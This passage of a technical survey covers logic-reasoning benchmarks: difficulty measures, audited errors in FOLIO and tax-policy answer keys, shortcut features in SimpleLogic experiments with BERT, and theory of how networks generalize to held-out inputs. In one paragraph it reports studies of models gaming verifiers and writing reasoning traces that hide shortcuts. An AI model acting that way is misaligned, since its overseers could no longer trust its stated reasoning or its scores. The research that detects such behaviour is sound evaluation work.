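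The number of rules, clauses or clues is the easiest measure of difficulty to set, but adding more can make a problem easier. Adding the clue "Peter lives in house 1" to a logic grid puzzle makes the puzzle longer but removes most of the work of solving it. In random 3-SAT, adding clauses makes problems harder up to a point, then easier.

The size of the search space is the number of possible answers before the solver applies any clues. For N knights and knaves it is 2ᴺ. For a logic grid with N houses and M attributes it is

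(N!)ᴹ

because the values of each attribute can go into the houses in N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 orders. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296 possibilities, and four houses with three attributes give 13,824, although both grids have twelve cells to fill.

This measure ignores the clues, which may shrink the space at once. One of Lin and colleagues' puzzles has three houses, three attributes and 216 possible grids, but a solver can place all three people without guessing. According to the clues, Eric drinks milk, the milk drinker is not in house 2, and the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. Eric cannot be in house 1, because no house is to its left, so he must be in house 3. Arnold is not in house 1, so he is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1.

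The number of conflicts comes closer to measuring the search. A conflict occurs when a solver's choices lead to a contradiction and it has to back up. Lin and colleagues run Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and average the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by forward chaining alone. However, the count depends on the solver's method, and some problems, such as the deep Prolog problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues, are easy for solvers but not for models.

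Hazra and colleagues add the satisfiability ratio, the share of all assignments that are solutions. It is 1/8 for the puzzle about A, B and C. Most of the models they tested did better when the ratio was higher, as one would expect if they sometimes found a solution by luck, but R1's accuracy barely depended on the ratio.

No single measure is enough, so a generator should store every measure with each problem and vary the measures separately where it can. Otherwise it is unclear why a score falls, as in Jiang and Zhai's experiment with if-then rules.

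### When the answer key is wrong

A solver gives the right answer to a formula, but that answer can be wrong for the text if the translation between them is inaccurate, as it often is.

FOLIO is a widely used benchmark of stories in English, each with conclusions to label true, false or unknown. It also includes translations of the sentences into first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the "and", "or" and "not" of the puzzle above. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited 275 of these translations in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half, then each other's half, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They judged 117 (42.5%) to be wrong. Of these, 29 broke the rules of the notation and 88 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning. In one story, the formula contains two spellings of Bonnie's name, so a solver would treat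 her as two people.

The 42.5% is the share of items with errors. Of the 275 items, 73 were whole stories averaging about six sentences, and one bad sentence made the whole story wrong. If every faulty item had just one bad sentence, about 18% of sentences would be wrong. The true-false-unknown labels had a lower error rate, with the reviewers correcting 17 of 202, or 8.4%. But when they ran Z3 on the original formulas, its answers differed from the original labels 18% of the time. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports similar mistakes in FOLIO's training set, including a faulty formula that may have led to a wrong label.

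Brunello and colleagues then asked three models to translate the sentences, and scored them against the original and the corrected formulas.

| Model | Accuracy with original key (%) | Accuracy with corrected key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

The corrections raised accuracy by 11 to 23 points and widened the gap between the best and worst models from 3.4 to 15.7 points. The faulty answer key had hidden most of that difference. The scores measure how well the models translate sentences, not how well they work out what follows from them. The models also received a corrected list of symbols to use, so clearer input may account for part of the gain.

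The reviewers also found that 17.8% of the items had more than one defensible reading. "Either … or" was a common cause, since it can allow or rule out both options being true. SATBench uses the phrase for clauses that allow both, as in "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". A model that reads such a clause as ruling out both being true could correctly find the puzzle unsolvable under that reading and still be marked wrong.

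Answers computed by a program can also be wrong if the program contains the wrong rule. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written policies to particular cases. In one, taxpayers must enter zero on a form when a certain subtraction comes out negative, but the program that computed the answer key kept the negative number. For one taxpayer, 7,102 − 8,192 became −1,090 instead of 0, so the key listed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Applying the zero rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

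In another benchmark, two errors cancelled out. The rules allow a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and for each dependent. For Alice, a taxpayer with one dependent, the program counted the dependent twice and left Alice out, which still gave the correct total of $4,000. For someone with no dependents, the same reasoning would give $0 instead of $2,000.

Scoring programs cause some of the largest errors. One deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the right answer was zero. When Xiao and Cai corrected both faults and rescored the same answers, the number accepted for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Xiao and Cai picked their benchmarks and many of their cases by hand, so their findings don't show how common such errors are.

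### Catching the errors

Counting the solutions to each item identifies those with no solution or more than one. Unsolvable items are useful if the answer key labels them unsolvable, as in SATBench, but harmful if the scoring requires a solution, as it did for some River Crossing puzzles in a well-known 2025 test of reasoning models.

Running the answer program again is a poor check because it repeats the same mistakes. A second program that uses a different method is better, and for small problems it can try every assignment. Changing one detail and working out the new answer by hand also helps. A version of Alice's tax case without the dependent would have exposed the cancelling errors.

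To check the wording, someone who has not seen the original formula can translate the finished text back into logic. The tester should then check that the two formulas are equivalent, not just whether each has a solution, by having a solver look for an assignment that satisfies one but not the other. For the mistranslated clause about Dr. Brown, the solver would find "project 0 but not project 1". *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026), which writes the text before the formal model, has two AI agents translate each item independently. If a sentence has several plausible readings, the tester can write a formula for each and keep the item only if they all lead to the same answer.

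Some checks need no logic, such as sorting the items by their exact text to find identical problems with different labels. Xiao and Cai found 279 such groups in one benchmark, and no model that answers consistently could get all of those items right. A tester can also run the scorer on answers already known to be right or wrong, including zeros, decimals and blanks.

People still have to judge whether a formula means the same as its sentence, which takes time. Brunello and colleagues used a language model, Gemma, to decide which items reviewers should see first. Gemma rarely objected to a correct formula, flagging about 3% of them in FOLIO. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, FOLIO reached 90% correct after the reviewer had checked 20% of the items, starting with those Gemma doubted. In random order, the reviewer had to check 76% to reach the same level. More than 97%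 of the items Gemma approved were correct, so a few errors would remain unless someone checked those as well.

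## Removing features that give the answer away

Even when every answer in a test is labeled correctly, a model can sometimes guess the answers from irrelevant features. If most long problems are true and most short ones are false, for example, a model can score well by judging length. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that such features are a serious problem in logic tests. They trained copies of one network on two samples of the same kind of problem, and near-perfect accuracy on one sample did not carry over to the other.

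### SimpleLogic

The problems came from SimpleLogic, a deliberately small set whose definition Alice's problem fits. Each problem has facts about Alice, if-then rules and one query, which is true if it is provable and false otherwise. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, at least one fact, and at most four rules per adjective. Each rule has one to three conditions, and depth runs from 0 to 6. All sentences follow fixed templates, so a model doesn't have to handle varied wording.

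The network was BERT, a close relative of the model in RuleTaker. It answered true or false without writing any steps. Before training it, Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT is large enough for the task. They worked out weights by hand so that the first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query, and each later layer carries out one pass of forward chaining. With n layers, such a network solves every SimpleLogic problem up to depth n − 2, which is depth 10 for the 12-layer version they used. They also built this network, and it got every problem right. The proof does not show that training will find such weights.

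### Two samplers

A sampler is the part of a generator that decides which problems to produce. If every possible SimpleLogic problem were equally likely to be chosen, more than 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because large problems vastly outnumber small ones. So the researchers wrote two samplers that cover all sizes.

The rules-first sampler sets the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and selects a query. Forward chaining then computes the label, which is the correct answer.

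The labels-first sampler first decides which adjectives will be true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that agree with that decision. If "kind" and "calm" are to be true and "loud" false, it may use "If kind, then calm" but not "If calm, then loud". It also arranges the adjectives in levels, so its problems have a more orderly structure than those from the rules-first sampler.

Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but the probability of a given problem can differ greatly between them. The researchers trained one copy of BERT on problems from each sampler, with equal numbers of problems at every depth, and a third copy on a mixture. The table gives percentage accuracy by depth.

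| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
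| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The rules-first copy's accuracy at depth 6 dropped from 95.5% to 57.3% when the problems came from the other sampler. The labels-first copy failed much earlier on the rules-first problems, with 53.0% at depth 2. Problems too hard for BERT can't explain these results, because each copy did very well on the problems that the other did badly on.

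The third copy, trained on both samplers, scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture. When the researchers altered the labels-first sampler slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

In Alice's problem, "loud" is not provable because nothing makes her shy. Adding the rule "If tall, then shy" makes it provable. No added rule can make "brave" unprovable, since the old proof still works. This property, called monotonicity, holds for SimpleLogic because its rules never contain "not". Under the closed-world assumption, a rule such as "If not shy, then calm" can stop applying when an added rule makes "shy" provable.

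With the adjectives and facts fixed, extra rules can only add conclusions, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rules-first sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model that always answered "true" at 80 rules would therefore be right 92.7% of the time without reading the rules. This relationship comes from logic itself, not from a mistake in the sampler, and it will appear in any sample unless someone deliberately removes it.

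The number of facts gives away information for the same reason. A less obvious giveaway is the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per statement, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

Alice's problem has two facts and three rules. The rules contain 2, 3 and 3 adjectives, so the problem's branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2. A rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one, so problems with a higher branching factor had fewer true answers in the rules-first sample.

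These relationships differ between samplers, which helps explain the failures in the table. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured them as correlations in their own versions of the two samples. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation between the number of facts and the label "true" was 0.12 in the rules-first sample and −0.17 in the labels-first sample. For the number of rules per fact, it was −0.14 and 0.44. A network that learns to rely on either correlation in one sample will be misled in the other, where the sign is reversed.

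### Balancing, and what it costs

To keep the number of rules from giving away the answer, Zhang and colleagues grouped the problems by number of rules and discarded some with the more common answer until each group was half true and half false. This discards almost none of the problems with 38 rules but leaves only 339 of the 2,322 with 80 rules, so the balanced sample would contain very few long problems. To keep the original mix of sizes, the researchers had to generate far more problems than they needed and discard most of them.

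The cost follows from the rarer answer. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the same answer, balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of them, so the generator has to produce

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. Combinations of features predict the answer better than single features do, which pushes p towards 1 and k up steeply.

| Problems with | Share that are true (%) | Times as many needed |
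|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 |

These are minimum figures, since each row covers only one setting and others may be more lopsided. Completely balancing even the number of rules alone would have taken too much computation. Covering up to 110 rules would have required generating about 56 million problems, which would have taken 200 hours on a 40-core computer. The researchers stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the sample and took 20 hours.

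A copy of BERT trained on the balanced rules-first sample scored 68.1% on labels-first problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original copy. This is decent evidence that relying on the rule count had hurt the original copy's performance on those problems. The researchers also tested the original copy on balanced problems, where its score at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They attributed the whole drop to reliance on the number of rules, which probably overstates its effect. The balanced problems seem to be somewhat harder, since the copy trained on balanced data also did worse on them than on the original ones (94.4% against 97.0%).

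Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing all such features is computationally infeasible. The figures support this conclusion for discarding problems from a random sample, but editing problems takes much less computation. Vompa and Tammet pair each problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. To make a true query false, for instance, their program removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, and usually replaces each with a similar but harmless one. This only doubles the size of the training set. In the rules-first sample, it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation for the strongest giveaway they measured, the number of rules that have the query as their conclusion, fell from 0.49 to 0.13. Some information about the answer remains, and a network might learn to recognize the edited problems and treat them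 differently.

Another easy method is to ask two queries about the same facts and rules, one true and one false. The number of rules, the number of facts and the branching factor are then the same for both answers, so a model can't use them to guess the answer. Only features of the query itself, such as how often it appears in the rules, can still give the answer away. The *RobustLR* test (2022) uses negation to control the split between true and false for each set of facts and rules.

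Depth can also give the answer away. The depth of an unprovable query depends on the direction of search, and Zhang and colleagues balanced the depth found by searching backward from the query. Vompa and Tammet found that forward depth still differed between provable and unprovable problems, because in most of the unprovable ones forward chaining ran out of new conclusions after only a few passes. A network could use the length of the forward search as a clue, so they balanced forward depth instead.

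### Had BERT learned to reason?

The paper concludes that BERT "has not learned to reason", because a network following the correct procedure would do equally well on problems from both samplers. The usual explanations for such a failure are weak here, since the test problems stayed within the size limits of the training problems, the wording never varied, and the network had enough layers.

The verdict is right for BERT in the sense that the trained network doesn't compute the correct answer throughout SimpleLogic. The result also held when *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the experiment. Its rules-first copy scored 50.0% on labels-first problems at depth 6, and 57.2% after balancing.

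BERT seems to have done more than count rules. The original rules-first copy got 96.0% of labels-first problems right at depth 3, which simple counts could hardly achieve on an unfamiliar sample. It had apparently learned a method that works on short proofs from either sampler but fails on longer ones. Balancing one feature recovered only about 11 points of the 38-point drop, and the experiment doesn't show whether other giveaways account for the rest. Labels-first problems also have a different structure, and a rules-first sample may contain very few deep problems like them, even though it could in principle contain any problem.

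### Models that write out their steps

BERT had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes a reasoning trace can write out the steps of forward chaining. Such a model may still use shortcuts. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a model of similar size that can generate text, to write a whole proof before its answer. The version trained on rules-first problems scored 84.5% on problems from the same sampler and 75.2% on labels-first problems. Training on balanced data raised the labels-first score to 83.2%, which suggests that the number of rules had still influenced the answers.

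They then had BART name only the next applicable rule. An ordinary program applied the rule, added the conclusion to the facts, and gave BART the updated problem. This system scored above 99.8% on every test sample, whichever sampler supplied the training data. Its rare mistakes included writing "courageous" where the rule said "fearless", a substitution carried over from pretraining on ordinary text. The program helped by keeping track of the proof and rejecting rules that didn't apply, although it seldom had to reject one. The single steps also ran forward from the facts, while the whole proofs ran backward from the query, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps per answer.

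Vompa and Tammet reran the crossed test in 2026 with small networks of a more recent design, trained from scratch on rules-first problems up to depth 6. Without written steps, the basic network scored 87.9% on rules-first problems and 56.8% on labels-first ones. With written steps, it scored 95.4% and 81.1%, which narrowed the gap from 31 points to 14. Adding the near-twins to the training data raised the scores with written steps to 99.1% and 94.5%, though some of that gain may come from having twice as much data. Without written steps, the same addition lowered the basic network's score on rules-first problems to 55.7%, apparently because it had little else to learn from once the shortcuts were weaker.

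The two researchers also gave both kinds of problem to existing models with around 30 billion weights, using a prompt that explained forward chaining. The models were near chance on labels-first problems from depth 2 onwards when they answered without written steps, but Qwen3-30B stayed above 90% accuracy on both kinds when it wrote out its steps. This is the most direct evidence that BERT's failure does not extend to larger models that write out their steps, at least up to depth 6.

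In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) tested models on SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11. They used two test sets of 3,600 problems each, one with ordinary adjectives and the other with random strings such as "a#d}". GPT-5 scored 100% on both. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with real words and 65% with random strings. GPT-4.1, which had to answer without a reasoning trace, scored about 65% on both. In a run with real words and an improved prompt, it recognized 90% of the unprovable queries at depth 7 but only 20% of the provable ones, so it was mostly answering "false".

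GPT-5's perfect score is hard to explain by counting, since counts almost never determine an answer with certainty. However, the problems all came from one generator, so the score doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on problems sampled another way. Opus's drop in accuracy on random strings is harder to interpret. Opus may have relied on familiar words, but random strings also use more tokens, and the researchers capped the output at 5,000 tokens and counted any call that kept failing as an answer of "false".

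Other work suggests that a model can produce a reasoning trace and still use a shortcut. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models to compute (a − b) × c in arithmetic modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever a − b is even. The models relied more on skipping the intermediate step on problems with such values of c. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models, including the GPT-5 family, on finding the rule that classifies a set of trains, and reports systematic shortcuts. A convincing trace therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies a more practical criterion by removing the suspected hint and checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

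### Checking a test for giveaways

Before running any language model, a tester can fit a simple predictor whose inputs are only counts, not the rules themselves. These can include the numbers of facts, rules and adjectives, the branching factor, and how often the query appears, both overall and as a conclusion. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, is enough to start with, and a small decision tree can pick up combinations of features. The tester fits the predictor on some of the problems and measures its accuracy on others. With 10,000 test problems, half of them with the answer "true", chance accuracy is 50% give or take one point, so a score of 55% shows that the counts reveal something about the answers. This check is worth repeating at each depth. The predictor should stay simple, because a large network with access to the full text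 might succeed by solving the problems.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies this kind of audit to a benchmark of paired true and false answers, using six features computed from the answer text alone. It then removes items until the leakage from these features falls below a chosen threshold. With logic problems, the tester doesn't have to shrink the test, because the generator can replace the removed items.

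The tester next balances the features that can be balanced. Paired queries balance every feature of the facts and rules at once, and near-twins reduce the imbalance that remains. A solver has to recompute the label after each edit, since removing one rule may leave another proof intact. The tester then reruns the predictor and reports its score next to the model's. If the predictor still scores 60% from counts alone, a model's 70% is much less impressive than it would be against a 50% baseline.

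Whatever the predictor finds, the tester should use a second sampler, because no list of features is complete. The second sampler should build problems in a different order, as labels-first does, but keep the same wording, size limits and range of depths. If the tester trains the model, training on each sampler and testing on the other shows whether one sampler's problems are simply harder. That isn't possible with a commercial model, so the tester should compare problems of equal depth and size and treat a small gap between samplers with caution. At least one more sampler is worth keeping out of both training and tuning the test, because the copy of BERT trained on both samplers passed both tests but failed on a slight variation.

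## Holding out part of the input space

In the SimpleLogic experiment, either sampler could produce any problem, so a network trained on one sampler's problems might still have seen a few typical of the other. A stricter test is to divide the possible inputs into two regions, train the network on one and test it on the other. Testers often hold out longer proofs, but any set of inputs can be held out, and the theory is clearest when the inputs are short strings of bits.

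### Generalization on the unseen

Abbe and colleagues, who introduced this test in 2023, call it generalization on the unseen. Let f be the function to learn and U the held-out region. The network trains on everything outside U until it gets all of it right, and ends up computing some function g. Its score is

error on the unseen = average of loss(g(x), f(x)) over all x in U

where the loss is usually the squared difference. A bad score can't come from a failure to learn the training region, since the network has learned it perfectly. The score depends only on how the network fills in the part that training left blank. Infinitely many functions agree with f outside U, so this is the plus and quus problem in a form small enough to calculate.

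The calculation treats functions of bits as polynomials. If each bit is 1 or −1, every function of the bits equals exactly one weighted sum of products of different bits. For three voters who each vote 1 or −1, the majority is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

Powers never appear, because x² is always 1. The degree is the number of bits in the largest product, here 3.

An interpolator is a function that agrees with f on every training input. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the least weight on large products, where the weight on each size of product is the sum of the squared coefficients for that size. Interpolators are compared on the largest size first, with ties broken on the next largest and so on, which always leaves exactly one.

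Suppose the target function is x₁x₂, which is 1 when the two bits match and −1 when they differ. If x₁ is 1 in every training example, then x₁x₂ equals x₂ on the training data, so x₂ alone fits that data and has degree 1 instead of 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | Lowest-degree fit x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |

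The fit is wrong on every input with x₁ = −1. A network could also learn a blend of the two functions, (1 − a)x₂ + a·x₁x₂, which fits the training data for any a. On the held-out inputs, the blend equals (1 − 2a)x₂, while the target is −x₂. Abbe and colleagues call a the leakage. When a = 0, the network has learned the minimum-degree interpolator, and when a = 1, it has learned the target.

In the voting example, suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2. When both vote −1, this equals 2x₃ − 1. If voter 3 votes 1, the result is 1, even though the majority voted −1.

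### What the theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues proved that some simple networks learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Their main theorem covers random features models, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how much each unit contributes to the output. With d input bits, a typical unit's component along any particular product of k bits has an average squared size of only about 1/dᵏ, so the trained weights need a total squared size of around dᵏ to output that product. Gradient descent starts from zero in this setup and finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it uses products of many bits only when products of fewer bits can't fit.

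The proof assumes that f depends on a fixed number of bits while the total number of bits and units grows without limit. It also puts a condition on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. ReLU, a common activation function, meets this condition only partly. With one bit frozen, a ReLU model replaced a product of three bits with a product of two. When the original product had four bits, the model split the weight equally between it and the three-bit product that could have replaced it.

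Two further theorems cover linear networks, which only add and scale their inputs, when the target is linear and one bit is frozen. If the starting weights are small enough, these networks learn functions that barely depend on the frozen bit.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, on three functions of 15 bits. Averaged over ten runs, the learned functions were very close to the minimum-degree interpolators. Results varied more with causal attention, where each position can use only earlier ones, as in most language models. Without position markers, the leakage on two-bit products then ranged from about 0 to 0.55, depending on where the two bits were in the input, but it was at most 0.17 when markers were added.

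Lintilhac (2026) also points out in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that the evidence was limited to experiments and much simpler networks. The paper proves that transformers can generalize well on low-degree functions, but the proof applies only to an idealized learner that finds solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained a standard transformer on the two-bit product using three of the four combinations of bits. In all five runs it got 100% of the seen inputs right and 0% of the unseen ones. They then added a mask, a set of adjustable numbers that initially steers attention towards the bits the rule combines, and accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to 100%. For the majority of three bits, the mask raised it from 60% to 100%. When they built the same pattern into the ordinary attention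 weights instead, accuracy on the two-bit product stayed at 0%. They attribute this to training erasing the pattern. Designing such a mask requires knowing which bits matter, so the designer gives the network part of the rule.

### Freezing one bit

The simplest way to hold out part of the input space is to freeze a single bit during training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) call this the canonical holdout in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, and connect the resulting error to the bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer on a random input. A tester can compute this influence before training.

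The minimum-degree interpolator treats the frozen bit as if it were still 1. It is therefore wrong on a held-out input exactly when flipping that bit changes the answer. For a function that takes only the values 1 and −1, the share of held-out inputs that the interpolator gets wrong equals the influence of the frozen bit.

One of their examples has four bits, with x₁ as a pointer. If x₁ is 1, the answer is x₂x₃, and if x₁ is −1, the answer is x₃x₄. Freezing x₂ at 1 gives a fit that outputs x₃ in the first case and x₃x₄ in the second. This fit is wrong on the half of the held-out inputs where x₁ is 1, which matches x₂'s influence of 1/2. Freezing x₃ would make every held-out answer wrong because x₃ appears in both products. The researchers proved the link between influence and error for linear models, and their experiments with transformers and other multilayer networks closely matched it.

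A held-out region makes a poor test when the frozen bit has little influence. For example, the AND of 20 bits is true only if all 20 are true. Flipping one bit changes the answer only when the other 19 are true, which happens in one random input out of 524,288. A network that ignored the frozen bit would therefore score almost 100% on random inputs from the held-out region. The tester should instead choose inputs on which the bit changes the answer.

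### Using the bias to train faster

The bias towards low degree can also make training more efficient. If at most one of two bits is −1, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals x₁x₂. More generally, if the training inputs contain at most r bits equal to −1, some polynomial of degree r or less fits the target function on them. The degree curriculum of Abbe and colleagues starts with inputs that have few −1s and adds inputs with more −1s whenever the error falls below a threshold. At each stage, the network then only has to learn products of slightly more bits than those it has already learned.

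A multilayer network failed to learn the product of 30 bits with ordinary training, even with 100,000 examples, but succeeded with the curriculum. Because the curriculum ends with the whole input space, it helps the network learn rather than extrapolate. To improve extrapolation, the researchers tried penalizing a transformer whenever reordering the bits changed its output. On a target with a rotational symmetry, this cut the error on the held-out region from 8.14 to 0.95. Like the mask, the penalty provides information about the rule that isn't in the examples.

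### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, tested whether models still learn a lowest-degree fit when inputs can take more than two values. They proved that random features models do if their random weights are very small, or if the input values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With ordinary integers and standard random weights, the models can learn a higher-degree fit instead. In one case, the target was always 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training. The constant function 1 fits the training data and has degree 0, but the model learned (2/5)x₁ + 3/5.

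A transformer departed further from the lowest degree. The target was x₁x₂, each input was −1, 0 or 1, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was 1 in every training example. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits. At a moderate learning rate, the transformer instead settled very close to

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²) / 2

which has degree 4. It looks like a strange choice, but for these values the formula simply gives the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Degree made a simple function look complicated.

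### The AND of 20 bits

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, had already found a case where the minimum-degree account makes the wrong prediction for bits. The target was the AND of 20 bits, written as 0 and 1. Half of the training examples were all 1s, with the answer 1. The other half had a single 0 in the first 15 bits, with the answer 0. The last five bits were always 1 in training. In the test, any 0 was among those last five. A decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, scored 100%.

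The minimum-degree interpolator ignores bits that never change in training. Here it is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14

which is 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1 and 0 when one of them is 0. On every test input those 15 bits are all 1, so it always answers 1. That is right for the all-1s half of the test and wrong whenever there is a 0, giving a predicted accuracy of 50%.

The counterexample tests only five new inputs, those with a single 0 in one of the last five places, because the all-1s input was also in the training data. Another linear fit, the sum of all 20 bits minus 19, gets those five right. Both fits have degree 1, and the tie-breaking rule selects the first only because it puts weight on fewer bits. The experiment therefore counts against the tie-breaking rule but is compatible with a general bias towards low degree.

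### Short programs

Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is their version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. It leaves out operations that a transformer could carry out in theory but that would be hard for it to learn, such as arithmetic on positions.

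In RASP-L, the AND of 20 bits is a one-line program that outputs 0 if any bit is 0. A single attention layer can do this. Ignoring the last five bits would take an extra instruction, so the shortest program is also the correct one.

The account may also explain why the transformer learned the smaller of two numbers, since RASP-L has an operation for taking a minimum. But the evidence is mixed, because on the corresponding problem with only 1 and −1, Abbe and colleagues' encoder-only transformer learned something close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead of the minimum.

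Abbe and colleagues reply that cases like the AND are "boundary cases", in which the target uses all or nearly all of the input bits. They trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one frozen. The network almost recovered the true function when the input contained only those four bits, but quickly reverted to the minimum-degree interpolator as they added a few irrelevant bits. Zhou and colleagues don't consider the two sets of results inconsistent either, since neither group claims that its account applies everywhere. A test problem with no irrelevant variables may therefore be unusually easy to extrapolate on.

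The short-program account is hard to use for prediction because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for an arbitrary training set. The shortest program can also be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule shorter than the intended one that agrees with it on all the training data. "Copy x₂" is shorter than "multiply x₁ by x₂", so both accounts predict failure when x₁ is always 1 in training.

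*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if any learner can guarantee a certain kind of extrapolation to longer inputs on a class of functions, then a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the training data can too. Such a learner is generally impossible to run in practice, and ordinary training may behave differently.

What counts as simple also depends on the network. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that no fit is better than another when averaged over all the functions that agree with the training data. A network therefore needs biases that match the target function to succeed. They also analysed simplified attention models and found that each learns a lowest-degree fit. The building blocks used to measure degree depend on how the model represents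 positions, so the same function can be low-degree for one design and high-degree for another.

### When the training data still contains the answer

A network can sometimes infer a missing part of a rule from indirect evidence. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight patterns, and Gray removed one pattern's output from the training signal. Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the correct output, so methods that copy the most similar examples get the missing one wrong.

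The transformers predicted four steps in a row, with each prediction feeding into the next, so a wrong guess for the missing pattern caused errors in later cells that still had a training signal. With short training, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing output. Longer training on patterns that had failed at first succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. For a rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the network predicted only one step at a time.

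Gray used a solver to confirm that two steps of data determine the hidden outputs, while one step does not. When a bit is frozen, by contrast, the training data contains no information about what happens when that bit changes. Gray's result refutes the claim that transformers can only copy from similar examples, but it gives no reason to expect success where several rules fit the data equally well.

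Models sometimes fail to tell these situations apart. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested networks on a wave-like function far outside the training range. Once a model had recovered the exact formula, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions, but groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions. With logic problems, a tester can use a solver to look for two permitted rules that both fit the training data but disagree on a held-out input. If the solver finds such a pair, the training data alone don't determine the answer.

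### Breaking one rule and keeping the other

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) instead train a model on strings that always obey two rules, then give it the start of a string that already breaks one. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, but it has three b's and two a's, so the model can still follow the equal-numbers rule by adding one a and stopping.

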